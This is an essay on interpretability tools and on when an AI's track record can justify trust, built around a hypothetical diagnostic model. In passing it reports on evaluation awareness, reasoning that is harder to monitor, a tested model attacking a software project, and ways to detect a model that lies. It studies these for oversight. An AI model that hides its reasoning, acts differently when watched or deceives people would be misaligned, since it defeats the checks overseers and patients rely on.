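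Lindsey and colleagues tested the links by inhibiting one group of features at a time, setting its activations to a negative multiple of their original values. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" and left "Texas" mostly unchanged. When they inhibited "say a capital", the model completed the sentence with something that wasn't a capital.

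In the best test, the researchers ran the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found the features that represented California. When they then inhibited the "Texas" features on the Dallas prompt and activated the "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

The prompt still mentioned Dallas, so a model that relied only on a memorised link between Dallas and Austin should still have answered "Austin". The answer instead changed to the capital of California, which indicates that later parts of the network looked up the capital of whichever state was represented. Swapping in places that aren't US states also worked, though some swaps needed a stronger intervention, perhaps because those features fit less naturally into a computation about states.

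This is about the best possible evidence for an unstated intermediate step. But it doesn't show how much the shortcut contributed when nobody was interfering, and it concerns one sentence about a very well-known fact.

### Adding 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues asked the same model for 36 + 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got that, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

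The attribution graph showed a different method, with two calculations running in parallel. In the approximate one, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 led to a feature for a sum near 92. The other used only the last digits, adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 to get a sum ending in 5. Together they give 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5.

So the model's explanation described a correct way to add the numbers, but not the one it had used. Lindsey and colleagues point out that a model learns to add and learns to explain addition by different processes. It learns to explain by imitating explanations in its training text, which doesn't require its explanations to match its calculations. Similarly, in the hint experiments, models' written reasoning often left out what had changed their answers, but in this case researchers also identified what the model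 had actually done.

They also found that the feature for adding 6 and 9 was active in texts that didn't look like arithmetic. In one, the model had to predict the year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the "6 + 9" features with "9 + 9" features, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. The model had apparently learned a piece of addition that it could use in many places, which is better evidence of a general method than any number of correct sums.

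### A diagnosis

Another of their cases is close to C's. They described a 32-year-old woman, 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. They asked the model which one other symptom a doctor should ask about. The model's answer was "visual disturbances", which are a sign of preeclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy condition.

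The prompt never mentioned preeclampsia, but features for it were active. Features for the woman's pregnancy influenced them the most by far, followed by features for her blood pressure and then those for the other findings. The preeclampsia features activated features for other symptoms of preeclampsia. Features for disorders of the bile system, a rival explanation, were also active. When the researchers inhibited the preeclampsia features, the model's most likely answer changed to decreased appetite, a common symptom of bile system disorders.

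A doctor could use this trace to see which diagnosis was behind the model's question and which findings counted most, and could disagree with either. If the pregnancy had outweighed everything else in a patient whose blood pressure was normal, the doctor would have reason to worry about the model's judgement.

Another of their medical cases was less clear. A man of 45 had fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles, and the model suggested asking about chest pain. Its written explanation gave sensible reasons, including that chest pain could indicate a heart attack. In the graph, the swelling and breathlessness activated "heart failure" features, as one would expect. But the features for acute coronary syndrome (a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart) received only weak input from his symptoms. The researchers couldn't tell whether the model was comparing the two diagnoses. They concluded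 that models seem to use many rules of thumb at once, some more medically sound than others.

### How much the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues found their graphs satisfying for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and they say that even in these cases their findings cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. An account of a difficult diagnosis may therefore not be as clear as the Dallas example.

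The gaps also make it hard to show that something *didn't* happen. When the model wrote rhyming couplets, the researchers found features for the rhyming word active before it started the second line in only about half of the poems. Those cases suggest that it was planning ahead. In the others, the model may not have planned, or the replacement model may have had no feature for the planned word. Similarly, if no "template code" feature appeared in a graph of C's diagnosis, the code's influence might still be hidden in an error node.

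Treating attention as fixed means that a graph might show that information from a line at the top of the patient's record reached the diagnosis, but not why the network retrieved that line instead of the blood tests.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, points out more generally that researchers may correctly identify a computation that contributes to a behaviour without knowing whether it is enough to produce the behaviour by itself or does so only together with other mechanisms.

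Features can also be hard to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues describe their short labels as very rough and say the notion of a feature is still fuzzy. Someone who labels a feature "kidney disease" after reading twenty passages may not notice that it also responds to any discussion of dialysis machines.

Some of this difficulty may come from the tools. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for neurons that seemed to do several unrelated jobs, and that researchers can study neurons directly. In 2023, an Anthropic team rated the neurons of a small language model for interpretability on a scale of 0 to 14, and the median neuron scored 0. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, counts positive and negative activations separately and estimates that roughly 90% of the neurons in the much newer Qwen3-32B have one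 main job and about 7% have two related jobs. He thinks many apparently unrelated jobs are offshoots of a single one. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters.

If he is right, researchers could avoid the errors a replacement model introduces. But he presents this as a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on how one treats weak activations and what counts as a single job. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* indicates that his work is disputed. Even if every neuron were perfectly clear, researchers would still have to work out how billions of connections between neurons produce an answer.

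### Several explanations for one behaviour

Two explanations of a network can both fit what it does and still conflict. Suppose a tiny network has to answer "yes" when a record contains exactly one of two warning signs. It has two internal units. U is 1 if at least one sign is present, and V is 1 if both are. The network answers "yes" when U − V = 1.

Here are two explanations of how it works:

- Checking: the network checks whether at least one sign is present and whether both are, and answers "yes" if only the first check succeeds.
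- Counting: the network counts the signs, storing the total as U + V, and answers "yes" if the total is 1.

Both explanations predict the right answer for every record. Both also pass a test in which we replace U and V with their values from another record, because the network then answers as it would for that record.

A finer intervention distinguishes the two explanations. We take a record with neither sign, so U and V are both 0, and change only V to 1. The total is now 1, so the counting explanation predicts "yes", while the checking explanation predicts "no" because the first check fails. The network outputs "no", since 0 − 1 isn't 1. However, a supporter of the counting explanation can object that no actual record could produce U = 0 and V = 1, so what the network does in that state is irrelevant to how it normally works.

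Méloux and colleagues, in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), investigated how common such conflicts are. They borrowed the idea of identifiability from statistics. An explanation is identifiable if no incompatible explanation meets the same standard of validity. In networks small enough to search thoroughly, they found many different circuits (parts of a network) that each reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly, and several valid interpretations of any given circuit. When they instead started with an algorithm and looked for where the network implemented it, they found several places for each algorithm. Many incompatible explanations passed even strict causal tests.

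These networks were very small, and it is unclear how far the result extends to language models. If a model uses the same features for thousands of different tasks, fewer descriptions of those features may fit. But nobody can list every candidate explanation for a model of that size, so researchers usually test the one they thought of and stop if it passes.

Some tests are also easier to pass than they look. In the Anthropic experiments, the researchers hold the altered activations in place up to a chosen layer. Effects up to that layer are guaranteed to match the direct effects in the graph, so agreement there is no evidence that the graph is right. Lindsey and colleagues therefore rely mostly on changes in the model's final output, such as the change from "Austin" to "Sacramento".

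How much this matters depends on what the explanations disagree about. In the example of the two warning signs, both explanations imply that both signs matter, which may be all a doctor needs. The disagreement would be more serious if one explanation of C's diagnosis included the claim that the patient's kidneys filter poorly, while another included only the claim that his record resembles those of other kidney patients. A doctor could check how well the kidneys filter, but the resemblance might be due to the template.

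### The work each case takes

Each attribution graph explains one token. Most methods for finding circuits have this restriction, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, and it remains difficult to explain behaviour that spans many tokens. If C writes a 300-token assessment, a complete explanation might need 300 graphs and an account of how they fit together.

People also have to interpret the graphs. Lindsey and colleagues grouped the features by hand and concede that their interface takes some time to learn. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) says of attribution graphs and similar tools that "they don't speak for themselves". AI agents can probably take over some of this work, though their interpretations need checking too. Cammarata recommends using agents to run experiments on a large scale.

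Members of Google DeepMind's interpretability team had concluded by the end of 2025 that most existing techniques struggle with the behaviour that matters most. The hard cases, unlike completing a sentence about Dallas, involve large models that act in complicated environments and reason at length. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) explains that the team had moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to solving particular safety problems, with measurable tests of progress.

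### Putting activations into words

A newer approach is to train a language model to describe another model's activations. One kind, an activation oracle, answers questions about them. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained oracles on about a million examples, each oracle starting as a copy of the model under study. Training took only 10 GPU hours for a model with 8 billion parameters and 90 for one with 70 billion. The doctors could then give C's activations to an oracle and ask, "Does the model believe that the patient has kidney disease?"

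*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used an oracle in this way to test whether a model believed it was being evaluated or was in actual use. The researchers asked the question with the two options in both orders, because an oracle may favour the option that comes last.

An oracle's answers can be uninformative or wrong. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a test in which about half of an oracle's free-text answers were too generic to check. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) examines blind spots, where a concept is present in the activations but the oracle doesn't report it. So an oracle that answers "no" to a question about the template code might just be unable to report on the code.

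Oracles also need training questions with known answers, and researchers rarely know what a model's activations represent. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) avoids the need for known answers by using two language models. A verbaliser turns an activation (here, the whole list of numbers for one token at one layer) into a short text, and a reconstructor predicts the activation from the text alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstructions, so the verbaliser learns to write texts that contain the information the reconstructor needs.

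Their measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstructions) / (average squared distance of the activations from their mean)

A reconstructor that always output the mean activation would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If the average squared error is 0.3 and the average squared distance from the mean is 1, the score is 0.7. The trained pairs scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

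A good score doesn't guarantee a true description. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a text can contain enough information to identify an activation while being wrong about what the activation does. In the same way, a letter addressed to "the doctor's house" may reach the right building years after the doctor moved out, because the postman knows which house people mean. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) raises the related problem that the score applies to the whole text, but users want to know whether each claim in it is true.

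Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their autoencoders confabulate. For example, the verbaliser might write that a text about a historical dynasty mentions a particular king when it doesn't. They found that the general theme was usually right even when the details were wrong, and that claims repeated across several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. A doctor should therefore trust "a patient with failing kidneys" more than "a patient with a potassium level of 6.1", especially if the first phrase appears at several neighbouring tokens.

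They checked their method in several other ways:

- Editing a description: they repeated the couplet experiment on Claude Opus 4.6, whose activations gave a description full of rabbits. They changed the rabbits to mice, turned both versions back into activations, and used the difference to alter the model's own activations. The model stopped ending the line with "rabbit" and usually ended it with "mouse" or "house", though this worked only about half the time.
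- Finding an independent cause: an early version of the same model sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that it had become fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers.
- Comparing situations: descriptions mentioned that the model was being tested more often when it was in fact being tested than in ordinary use. When the researchers made the tests more realistic, the descriptions mentioned this less often.

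The training example is strong evidence because the researchers could look for the faulty data without relying on the descriptions. The comparison is weaker evidence because the descriptions might reflect how artificial a text looks rather than any belief the model has about it.

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) later tried to measure such errors systematically. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, they separately scored how much information an explanation contains, whether the context supports its claims, and how well it is written. Their new training method rewards an explanation for indicating the whole range of activations that would fit it, instead of a single best guess. On three families of models, the method kept the gain in useful information while limiting the growth of confabulation.

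*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tested whether the descriptions could reveal that a hint had misled a model or that the model had silently made something up. This test is much more relevant to C than reconstruction is. All the scores improved early in training, but some got worse with longer training. Because training rewards reconstruction, developers could easily continue past the point where the descriptions are most useful for finding a model's reasons.

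Other tools produce lists of words instead of sentences. The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic introduced in 2026, estimates how small changes to the activations at one layer typically affect later ones, and uses that estimate to read out the concepts represented at the first layer. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that leaves out noisy data and more reliably finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. In the Dallas example, such a tool should list "Texas" at one of the middle layers, but showing that the model used this concept would require an intervention.

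### The shift towards immediate problems

Anthropic's interpretability team has also changed direction, according to the *Interpretability team priorities update* of 3 December 2026 (Lindsey, 2026). The team had mainly aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. It now concentrates on work likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with research that describes what models do at other levels of abstraction. Its priorities include detecting misbehaviour that a model doesn't mention in its reasoning and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour.

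One reason for the change is that written reasoning may be getting less useful for monitoring. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If C can weigh a whole record before writing anything, its written reasoning will reveal less about how it reached the diagnosis.

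Another is that developers need to investigate incidents. Lindsey mentions the UK AI Security Institute's test, in which Mythos 5 attacked a real software project. Investigators often need to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or what in its situation led it to act. They don't need a complete account of the network to find out, but if they look only for causes they already suspect, they can miss others. Avoiding such misses was part of the appeal of trying to understand everything.

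### A log of beliefs and reasons

Chalmers, in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), sets a goal closer to what the doctors want. He proposes "thought logging", in which a system uses facts about an AI's computation, and perhaps its environment, to produce a running list of as many of the AI's propositional attitudes as possible. These are attitudes towards claims, such as believing that a patient is ill or wanting him to have a blood test. Reason logging would add the reasons for each attitude, and mechanism logging would add the internal mechanisms responsible. He expects reason logging to be more helpful to ordinary people, and mechanism logging to scientists.

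A log for C might include these entries:

- believes that the patient's eGFR is 52;
- believes that his kidneys filter poorly, because his eGFR is 52;
- believes that he has chronic kidney disease, because his kidneys filter poorly and because his record has the code K7;
- wants the doctor to repeat the blood test.

A list of active features is much less informative, because a "kidney disease" feature represents only a concept, while a log entry has to record what C takes to be true and of whom. Each existing method supplies part of this information.

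| Part of the log | Methods that come closest | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Whether C believes a particular claim | Truth probes and activation oracles | Someone has to think of the claim first, and the answer may reflect only what C is treating as true in this conversation |
| Attitudes that nobody thought to ask about | Natural language autoencoders | The descriptions mix true claims with invented ones |
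| Reasons | Attribution graphs, with interventions | They link concepts more often than whole beliefs, and cover one token at a time |
| Mechanisms | Attribution graphs and studies of neurons | They capture part of the computation, and other explanations may fit too |
| Changes over time | Autoencoders or lenses applied to each token | They give separate readings without showing which beliefs persist |

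Chalmers notes that we have no such log for human beings, only piecemeal inferences from behaviour and a few known connections with brain states. With AI, researchers can at least record every activation and repeat a computation as often as they like. But to log a system's beliefs, they also need a standard for what counts as a belief, and an interpretationist and a representationalist could log different beliefs from the same activations.

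### Measuring a trace of the kidney diagnosis

Tracing C's computation could show whether C uses the laboratory value together with the template code or only as a backup, which changing the patient's record couldn't show. Suppose the researchers find two groups of features in C, which they label "poor filtering" and "template K7". They then inhibit the template features inside the network while leaving the record unchanged.

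| | If C uses both cues at once | If the laboratory value is a backup |
|---|---|---|
| Activation of "poor filtering" before the intervention | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Activation of "poor filtering" after the intervention | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| C's confidence in P after the intervention | 0.75 | 0.75 |

C is equally confident in both cases, so its answers alone wouldn't distinguish them. But in the backup case, the template features had kept "poor filtering" almost switched off, and the laboratory value did very little to produce the original diagnosis. On a causal account, the laboratory value would therefore hardly count as one of C's grounds.

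We can now compare the trace with the four requirements for inspecting C's grounds: content, causal role, generality and completeness about rival grounds.

If the label "poor filtering" is accurate, it gives a doctor something to dispute. To check the label, the researchers should test whether the features respond to an eGFR of 52 and to the same result described in words, but not to an eGFR of 95. These tests alone can't show whether the features represent how this man's kidneys work or which words tend to appear in records like his, because that depends on which theory of representation is right.

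Interventions are best at establishing a causal role. If inhibiting "poor filtering" lowers C's confidence in the diagnosis for a record without the template code, and putting in the activations from a healthy patient's record has the same effect, the researchers have good evidence that C's answer depends on the information those features carry. Some philosophers would still want to know whether C takes poor filtering to count in favour of the diagnosis. Miracchi Titus and Carter's "widgets" would pass the same tests. Graff would also ask for a normative attitude that an intervention doesn't reveal. More detailed tracing might show that C also represents the eGFR as good evidence, but someone who holds either view could ask the same question about that representation.

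A trace of one record shows only what happened with that record, so finding out whether the result generalizes takes more work. The addition features are encouraging, because the same "6 + 9" feature affected answers in very different texts. The researchers could likewise check whether "poor filtering" affects C's diagnoses of other patients and its advice about ibuprofen.

The trace is weakest on completeness. The researchers looked for the template code because they already suspected it. Other influences could be in the error nodes, in the attention patterns or in features they removed to make the graph readable. C's confidence might depend partly on the name of the hospital or the length of the notes. The researchers could report how much of the final answer they had traced to features they could label, and they could test other possible influences by changing the record. They could tell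 the doctors from the trace alone that the template code had affected the diagnosis, but not that they had found everything that affected it.

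## Deciding when a good record can stand in for inspected reasons

Tracing a single diagnosis through C takes a research team a lot of work and can still miss influences nobody suspected. A hospital couldn't do this for every patient, but it could count how often C is right. People already rely on many systems this way. *Computational Beliefs* (Grindrod 2019) gives the example of a driver who changes route because Google Maps reports a traffic jam. The driver's belief seems justified, even though the driver can't follow the algorithm behind it.

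### Computational reliabilism

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, defend this kind of reliance for computer simulations, which involve far too many steps for anyone to check. On their view, computational reliabilism, people are justified in believing a simulation's results if the simulation is a reliable process, one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. They adapted this from Alvin Goldman's more general theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Nobody has to follow the process, but people do need evidence that it is reliable. Durán and Formanek describe four sources of evidence:

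- verification and validation: checking that the program computes what its designers intended, and comparing its results with measurements;
- robustness: checking whether models built in different ways agree. Two simulations of a flu epidemic in Italy, for example, agreed closely on its timing and differed by 5–10% on how many people it affected;
- the history of the techniques used, including their failures;
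- expert knowledge, which helps in choosing assumptions and recognising implausible results.

For C, validation is the most useful of these. The doctors can compare its diagnoses with later test results. They could also compare C with another model, but agreement would be weaker evidence if both had learned from the same texts.

The methods of checking must be reliable too. If the doctors validate C against old diagnoses that were often wrong, a high score shows only that C makes the same mistakes. Durán and Formanek therefore require reasons for trusting each method, and they admit they can't say where this chain of reasons ends. Any account of evidence has this problem, but a hospital can reduce it by checking C against biopsies and repeated blood tests instead of earlier opinions.

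Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the view to machine learning. He holds that reliability is a tendency to be right across an appropriate range of cases, not merely a record of having been right. He describes three kinds of evidence for it: technical performance, how well the system implements established scientific concepts, and whether it has survived testing and debate among experts in the subject.

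Durán's main example is a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to distinguish criminals from other people by their faces. It used about 1,850 identity photographs and had an AUROC of 0.954. When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and retrained it, its accuracy fell to 48%, so it had evidently found some real difference between the original groups of photographs. Durán still denies that the network's output could justify anyone in believing that a man is a criminal. What counts as a crime depends on laws and social circumstances, and the network had no connection to what researchers know about either.

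One could object that the network just had a poor record, since 1,850 photographs may not be representative of people in general. That seems right, but we can't tell from the score alone. We need to know something about crime and photography to suspect that the result won't extend to new faces.

This sort of background check is harder for C. The programmers of a traditional medical system give it a written definition of kidney disease, which others can compare with a textbook. Nobody wrote one into C, so researchers have to question C at length or examine its activations to find out whether it uses anything like the medical concept. Much of the appeal of computational reliabilism was that it seemed to make looking inside a system unnecessary. In *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, Alvarado (2024) raises the related problem that an account of an artefact's reliability can't leave out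 its internal features.

### Conditions the record doesn't cover

*In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) discusses the European rocket Ariane 5, whose engineers reused software that had worked well on Ariane 4. The new rocket flew differently, and a number representing its horizontal velocity became too large for the software to store. About 37 seconds after launch, the rocket went off course and destroyed itself.

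Medical systems can have similar trouble when they move. IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended cancer treatments with some success in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark, as Durán reports, only a fraction of its outputs matched or nearly matched the local doctors' judgement. (The local doctors weren't necessarily right, but the American record couldn't settle that either.)

A much smaller change could affect C. Suppose the hospital uses C to decide which patients to call in for a blood test, so most of them have no recent eGFR on file. Without a laboratory value, C's confidence that our patient was ill was 0.78 with the template code K7 but only 0.20 without it. If the hospital buys new software that prints a different code, the hospital will no longer call him in, although he is just as ill. C's track record, however long, would not have revealed this dependence on the code.

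Buijsman argues in *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?* that we shouldn't measure reliability over all possible inputs, because an AI system may be reliable over a substantial local range and unreliable outside it. So the hospital should ask how reliable C is for patients and records like its own. But it is hard to know which similarities matter. Nobody would think to keep the template code the same unless an inspection had shown that C uses it. This is a good reason to inspect C occasionally even if the hospital mostly relies on C's track record, since one such discovery can show where that track record applies for thousands of patients.

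Rare errors are another problem. The philosopher Paul Humphreys argued that a single serious error can make us stop regarding a system as reliable, even if it barely changes the system's accuracy. A good record is also weak evidence that such errors won't happen. If C had a 0.3% chance of making a dangerous mistake with each patient, it would still have about a 5% chance of getting through 1,000 patients without one (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

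Durán replies that one serious error needn't change our assessment of a system's reliability if it was a random fault. We can check by running the program again under similar conditions. If the error recurs, it is very probably systematic, and we should then look for what was inadequate, incorrect or missing in the evidence of reliability. For example, the drug-monitoring system NarxCare wrongly flagged a woman as a drug user because her pets' prescriptions were listed under her name, a possibility nobody had considered when assessing the system. We can also limit what we claim, for instance by calling a face-recognition system reliable only for people without masks.

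Running the program again is less informative for C, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Suppose C recommends a dangerous drug to patients like ours in 2% of conversations. A second run would look fine 98% of the time, but the error would still be a stable feature of C, affecting about 200 of every 10,000 such patients. The doctors would need around 150 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once. Limiting the claim helps only with conditions that somebody has thought of, and nobody had thought of the template code.

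### Expertise and testimony

DuVall reaches a puzzling conclusion about how far people should trust language models. He takes eleven signs of a credible expert from the philosophers Alvin Goldman, Carlo Martini and Thomas Grundmann, and argues that a model could, at best, show eight of them:

- agreement with other experts;
- their approval;
- a good track record;
- an ability to teach;
- care about straying outside its field;
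- awareness of gaps in its knowledge;
- consistency;
- an ability to tell similar cases apart.

He doesn't count skill in answering objections as a sign of credibility, because a model always gives an answer, good or bad. He also thinks models can't be free of bias and aren't the sort of thing the scientific community selects as members. But eight signs are plenty, since he regards an expert with even one as minimally credible.

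He then asks whether we can be justified in believing something just because a model told us, as we often are with a person who isn't an expert. He argues that models don't meet the requirements of any of the three standard accounts of when such belief is justified. Reductionists require the hearer to have positive reasons for thinking the speaker trustworthy. Anti-reductionists let the hearer believe the speaker unless there is reason for doubt, which the hearer should watch for. Jennifer Lackey's dualism combines the two requirements and adds others, including a suitable environment. In one of her examples, Marvin asks a man what city he is in and gets a true answer, but he happens to have asked the only person in town who wouldn't have lied.

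According to DuVall, users can't watch a model for signs of trouble as they would watch a person, and they might always have reason to doubt it because it picks words by probability. He also thinks users who get a true answer are in much the same position as Marvin, because models are unreliable on so many topics.

The point about probability repeats the argument from next-word prediction and has the same gap. The comparison with Marvin is better, but it doesn't fit a hospital that has tested C on its own patients, because Marvin knew nothing about the people in the town. DuVall even allows that a model's reliability could supply the positive reasons Lackey requires. Specifying what the hearer knows therefore resolves much of the puzzle. Someone who has seen C's record on kidney patients may be justified in believing its diagnosis, while someone who knows nothing about C may not be.

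### The two laboratories

DuVall suggests several explanations for the puzzle without settling on one. The most interesting is that the signs of expertise concern results, while the accounts of testimony also concern how the speaker arrived at them. He imagines two laboratories whose predictions are equally accurate. Lab A does careful science, while Lab B makes all its decisions with a magic 8-ball, a toy that gives random answers to yes-or-no questions. He thinks we should trust Lab A more, and perhaps shouldn't trust Lab B at all, so trust must depend on more than accuracy.

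It matters why Lab B has been accurate. If it was lucky, it has no tendency to be right next time, so it isn't reliable in Durán's sense, and a computational reliabilist can agree that we shouldn't trust it. But luck quickly becomes implausible, because the chance of getting 20 yes-or-no predictions right by guessing is about one in a million. If Lab B were right thousands of times, we would have to conclude that its 8-ball was somehow connected to the facts and was not random.

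If C had a long record of correct diagnoses, it would be more like the strange instrument than the toy. It would be reasonable to use such an instrument for the kinds of question on which it had a good record. But Lab A would still have an advantage, because its scientists know what their methods assume and can predict when those methods will fail, while Lab B would discover a failure only after getting something wrong.

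### Explaining why C gave its answer

Elizabeth Fricker, whose 1994 paper is DuVall's example of reductionism, holds that a hearer should always assess a speaker's trustworthiness and that simply presuming it is gullible. Fricker counts a speaker as trustworthy on an occasion if the speaker is sincere (she believes what she asserts) and competent (what she sincerely asserts would be true). The hearer judges this by asking what best explains why the speaker said it. If a friend reports seeing flying saucers, she might be joking or confused, or she might really have seen them. The hearer should believe her only if the best explanation is that she is both sincere and competent.

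DuVall thinks this is hard with a language model because it has no obvious motives, tone of voice or body language. People also become more credible by sometimes declining to answer, whereas a model usually answers whether or not it knows.

However, the doctors can test explanations of C's answer in ways that wouldn't work with a friend, because they can't make a friend forget what she saw and ask her again. C might have output P because of the medical evidence, a consultant's note, the template code or a hint in the question. The doctors can change each of these in a new conversation, as they would to check C's stated reasons, and see which explanation fits the results.

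These tests are good evidence of competence. Sincerity is harder to establish because it requires belief. We don't ask whether a thermometer is sincere, since its reading doesn't depend on who is looking at it. But C's answer might depend on what the doctor wants to hear, so the doctors need a substitute for sincerity, such as evidence that C gives the same diagnosis to people who hope for different ones. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, proposes answering questions like this by treating AI systems as if they were human testifiers, without assuming that they have the intentions that testimony usually requires. The doctors can use Fricker's test in this way even if, as she has argued more recently, AI systems aren't testifiers.

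### Whether asking more of machines is a double standard

In 2019, John Zerilli and colleagues argued that people often demand more transparency from algorithms than from human decision-makers, and that this double standard is hard to justify. Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh replied in 2022 that algorithms should meet a higher standard in some situations.

Zerilli's side has a strong case, because people are opaque too and sometimes invent their reasons, as the shoppers who compared stockings did. If a hospital rejects C because nobody can trace its reasons, but accepts Doctor A's diagnoses without examining her brain, it needs to explain the difference.

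One difference is that people share a make-up. DuVall notes that if a neighbour says the fireworks start at five, we usually trust her because she probably formed her belief in much the same way we form ours. The same background knowledge lets us extend a person's record to new conditions. If Doctor A has diagnosed kidney disease accurately for years, a new code at the top of the page won't change her diagnoses. We can safely assume this without testing it because we know roughly how doctors read records, but the same assumption about C would be false.

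The hospital can apply the same standard to doctors and to C, which is that it should have good reason to expect the next case to go as well as the earlier ones. C needs more testing to meet that standard because people have less background knowledge about it than about doctors. C's mistakes may also spread further, since a hundred hospitals using it could all make the same mistake, while a hundred doctors will probably make different ones.

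Doctor A can't tell from shared make-up how a radiologist recognises a tumour, though, which is partly why radiologists have to pass exams. C is also easier to test in some respects, since the hospital can give it the same case a thousand times. It is fair to ask for more evidence about how C copes with unfamiliar records, but not to require a complete account of its computation before using it for anything, since nobody could give such an account of a doctor.

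### What each use requires

The amount of evidence needed depends on what people will do with the answer. In the table, "stated reasons" are those the system gives when asked, and "traced reasons" are those researchers find by studying and altering its activations.

| Use | Reliability | Stated reasons | Traced reasons | Why |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening aid: C chooses patients for a kidney test | Essential, measured on the hospital's own records | Unnecessary for each patient | Unnecessary for each patient, but an occasional inspection helps | A cheap test follows, so most false alarms do little harm |
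| Expert testimony | Essential | Essential, and checked by changing the evidence | Necessary if those checks fail, or if little else supports the answer | Someone has to weigh the answer against other evidence in a particular case |
| Scientific explanation | Helpful in choosing what to check | Essential, in a form people can follow and test | Usually unnecessary | The explanation can be correct however the system found it |
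| Judging whether a system lied | Not enough | Not enough, since they may be part of the lie | Necessary, along with tests of behaviour | Lying depends on what the system believed when it answered |

For screening, suppose that 1,000 of the hospital's 10,000 patients have kidney disease. C selects 930 of them for testing and misses 70. It also selects 900 healthy people, who each lose a morning. If the hospital's existing questionnaire misses 150 ill patients and sends as many healthy people for tests, C is better, and the doctors don't need to know why it chose each person. They should still test a random sample of the patients C passed over, because otherwise they would never learn how many ill patients it misses. They should also repeat the validation whenever the record software changes. Ratti and Zuchowski, in *Can We Test AI Like We Test Drugs?*, examine the idea of modelling standards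 for medical AI on those for introducing new treatments. Unlike a drug, a medical AI can stop working when a hospital changes its record templates.

The hospital should also measure how well the doctors do when they use C, not just how well C does alone. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) treats the way people and an AI system complement each other as one sign of how reliable they are together.

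Expert testimony requires more than a good record. Pigeons can quickly learn to detect cancerous masses on X-rays, according to the University of Oregon's *UO data ethicist cautions against overreliance on algorithms*. A reliable pigeon might help with screening, but a patient deciding whether to have an operation couldn't ask it about a second possible diagnosis. In court, an algorithm's answer may decide the case. Durán points out that a face-recognition error does more harm when the algorithm's answer is the main evidence than when DNA evidence can correct it. US federal courts already require expert witnesses to use reliable methods with known error rates, but an overall error rate doesn't show whether a particular suspect's photograph is one of the errors. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, similarly want trust in AI systems to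 depend on falsifiability as well as competence.

People can check a scientific explanation for themselves, so what happened inside the system that produced it matters much less. If C proposes that a hormone damages the kidneys, researchers can test the hormone. A good record would justify testing C's proposals before other people's, but although it could help show that a proposal is true, it couldn't make anyone understand it. Tracing becomes useful if C predicts kidney disease from a pattern it can't describe, because finding the pattern inside the network might give researchers a new hypothesis.

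A record is least useful for judging whether C lied, because a system can lie once despite being nearly always right, or be wrong often without lying. If C told our patient that his kidneys were fine, investigators could use probes and interventions to look for evidence that it believed otherwise, and compare its answer with what it told a doctor about the same medical record. They might still not find out, because lie detectors and circuit tracing have limits. The hospital may only be able to establish that C tells patients one thing and doctors another, but that would be reason enough to stop using it.
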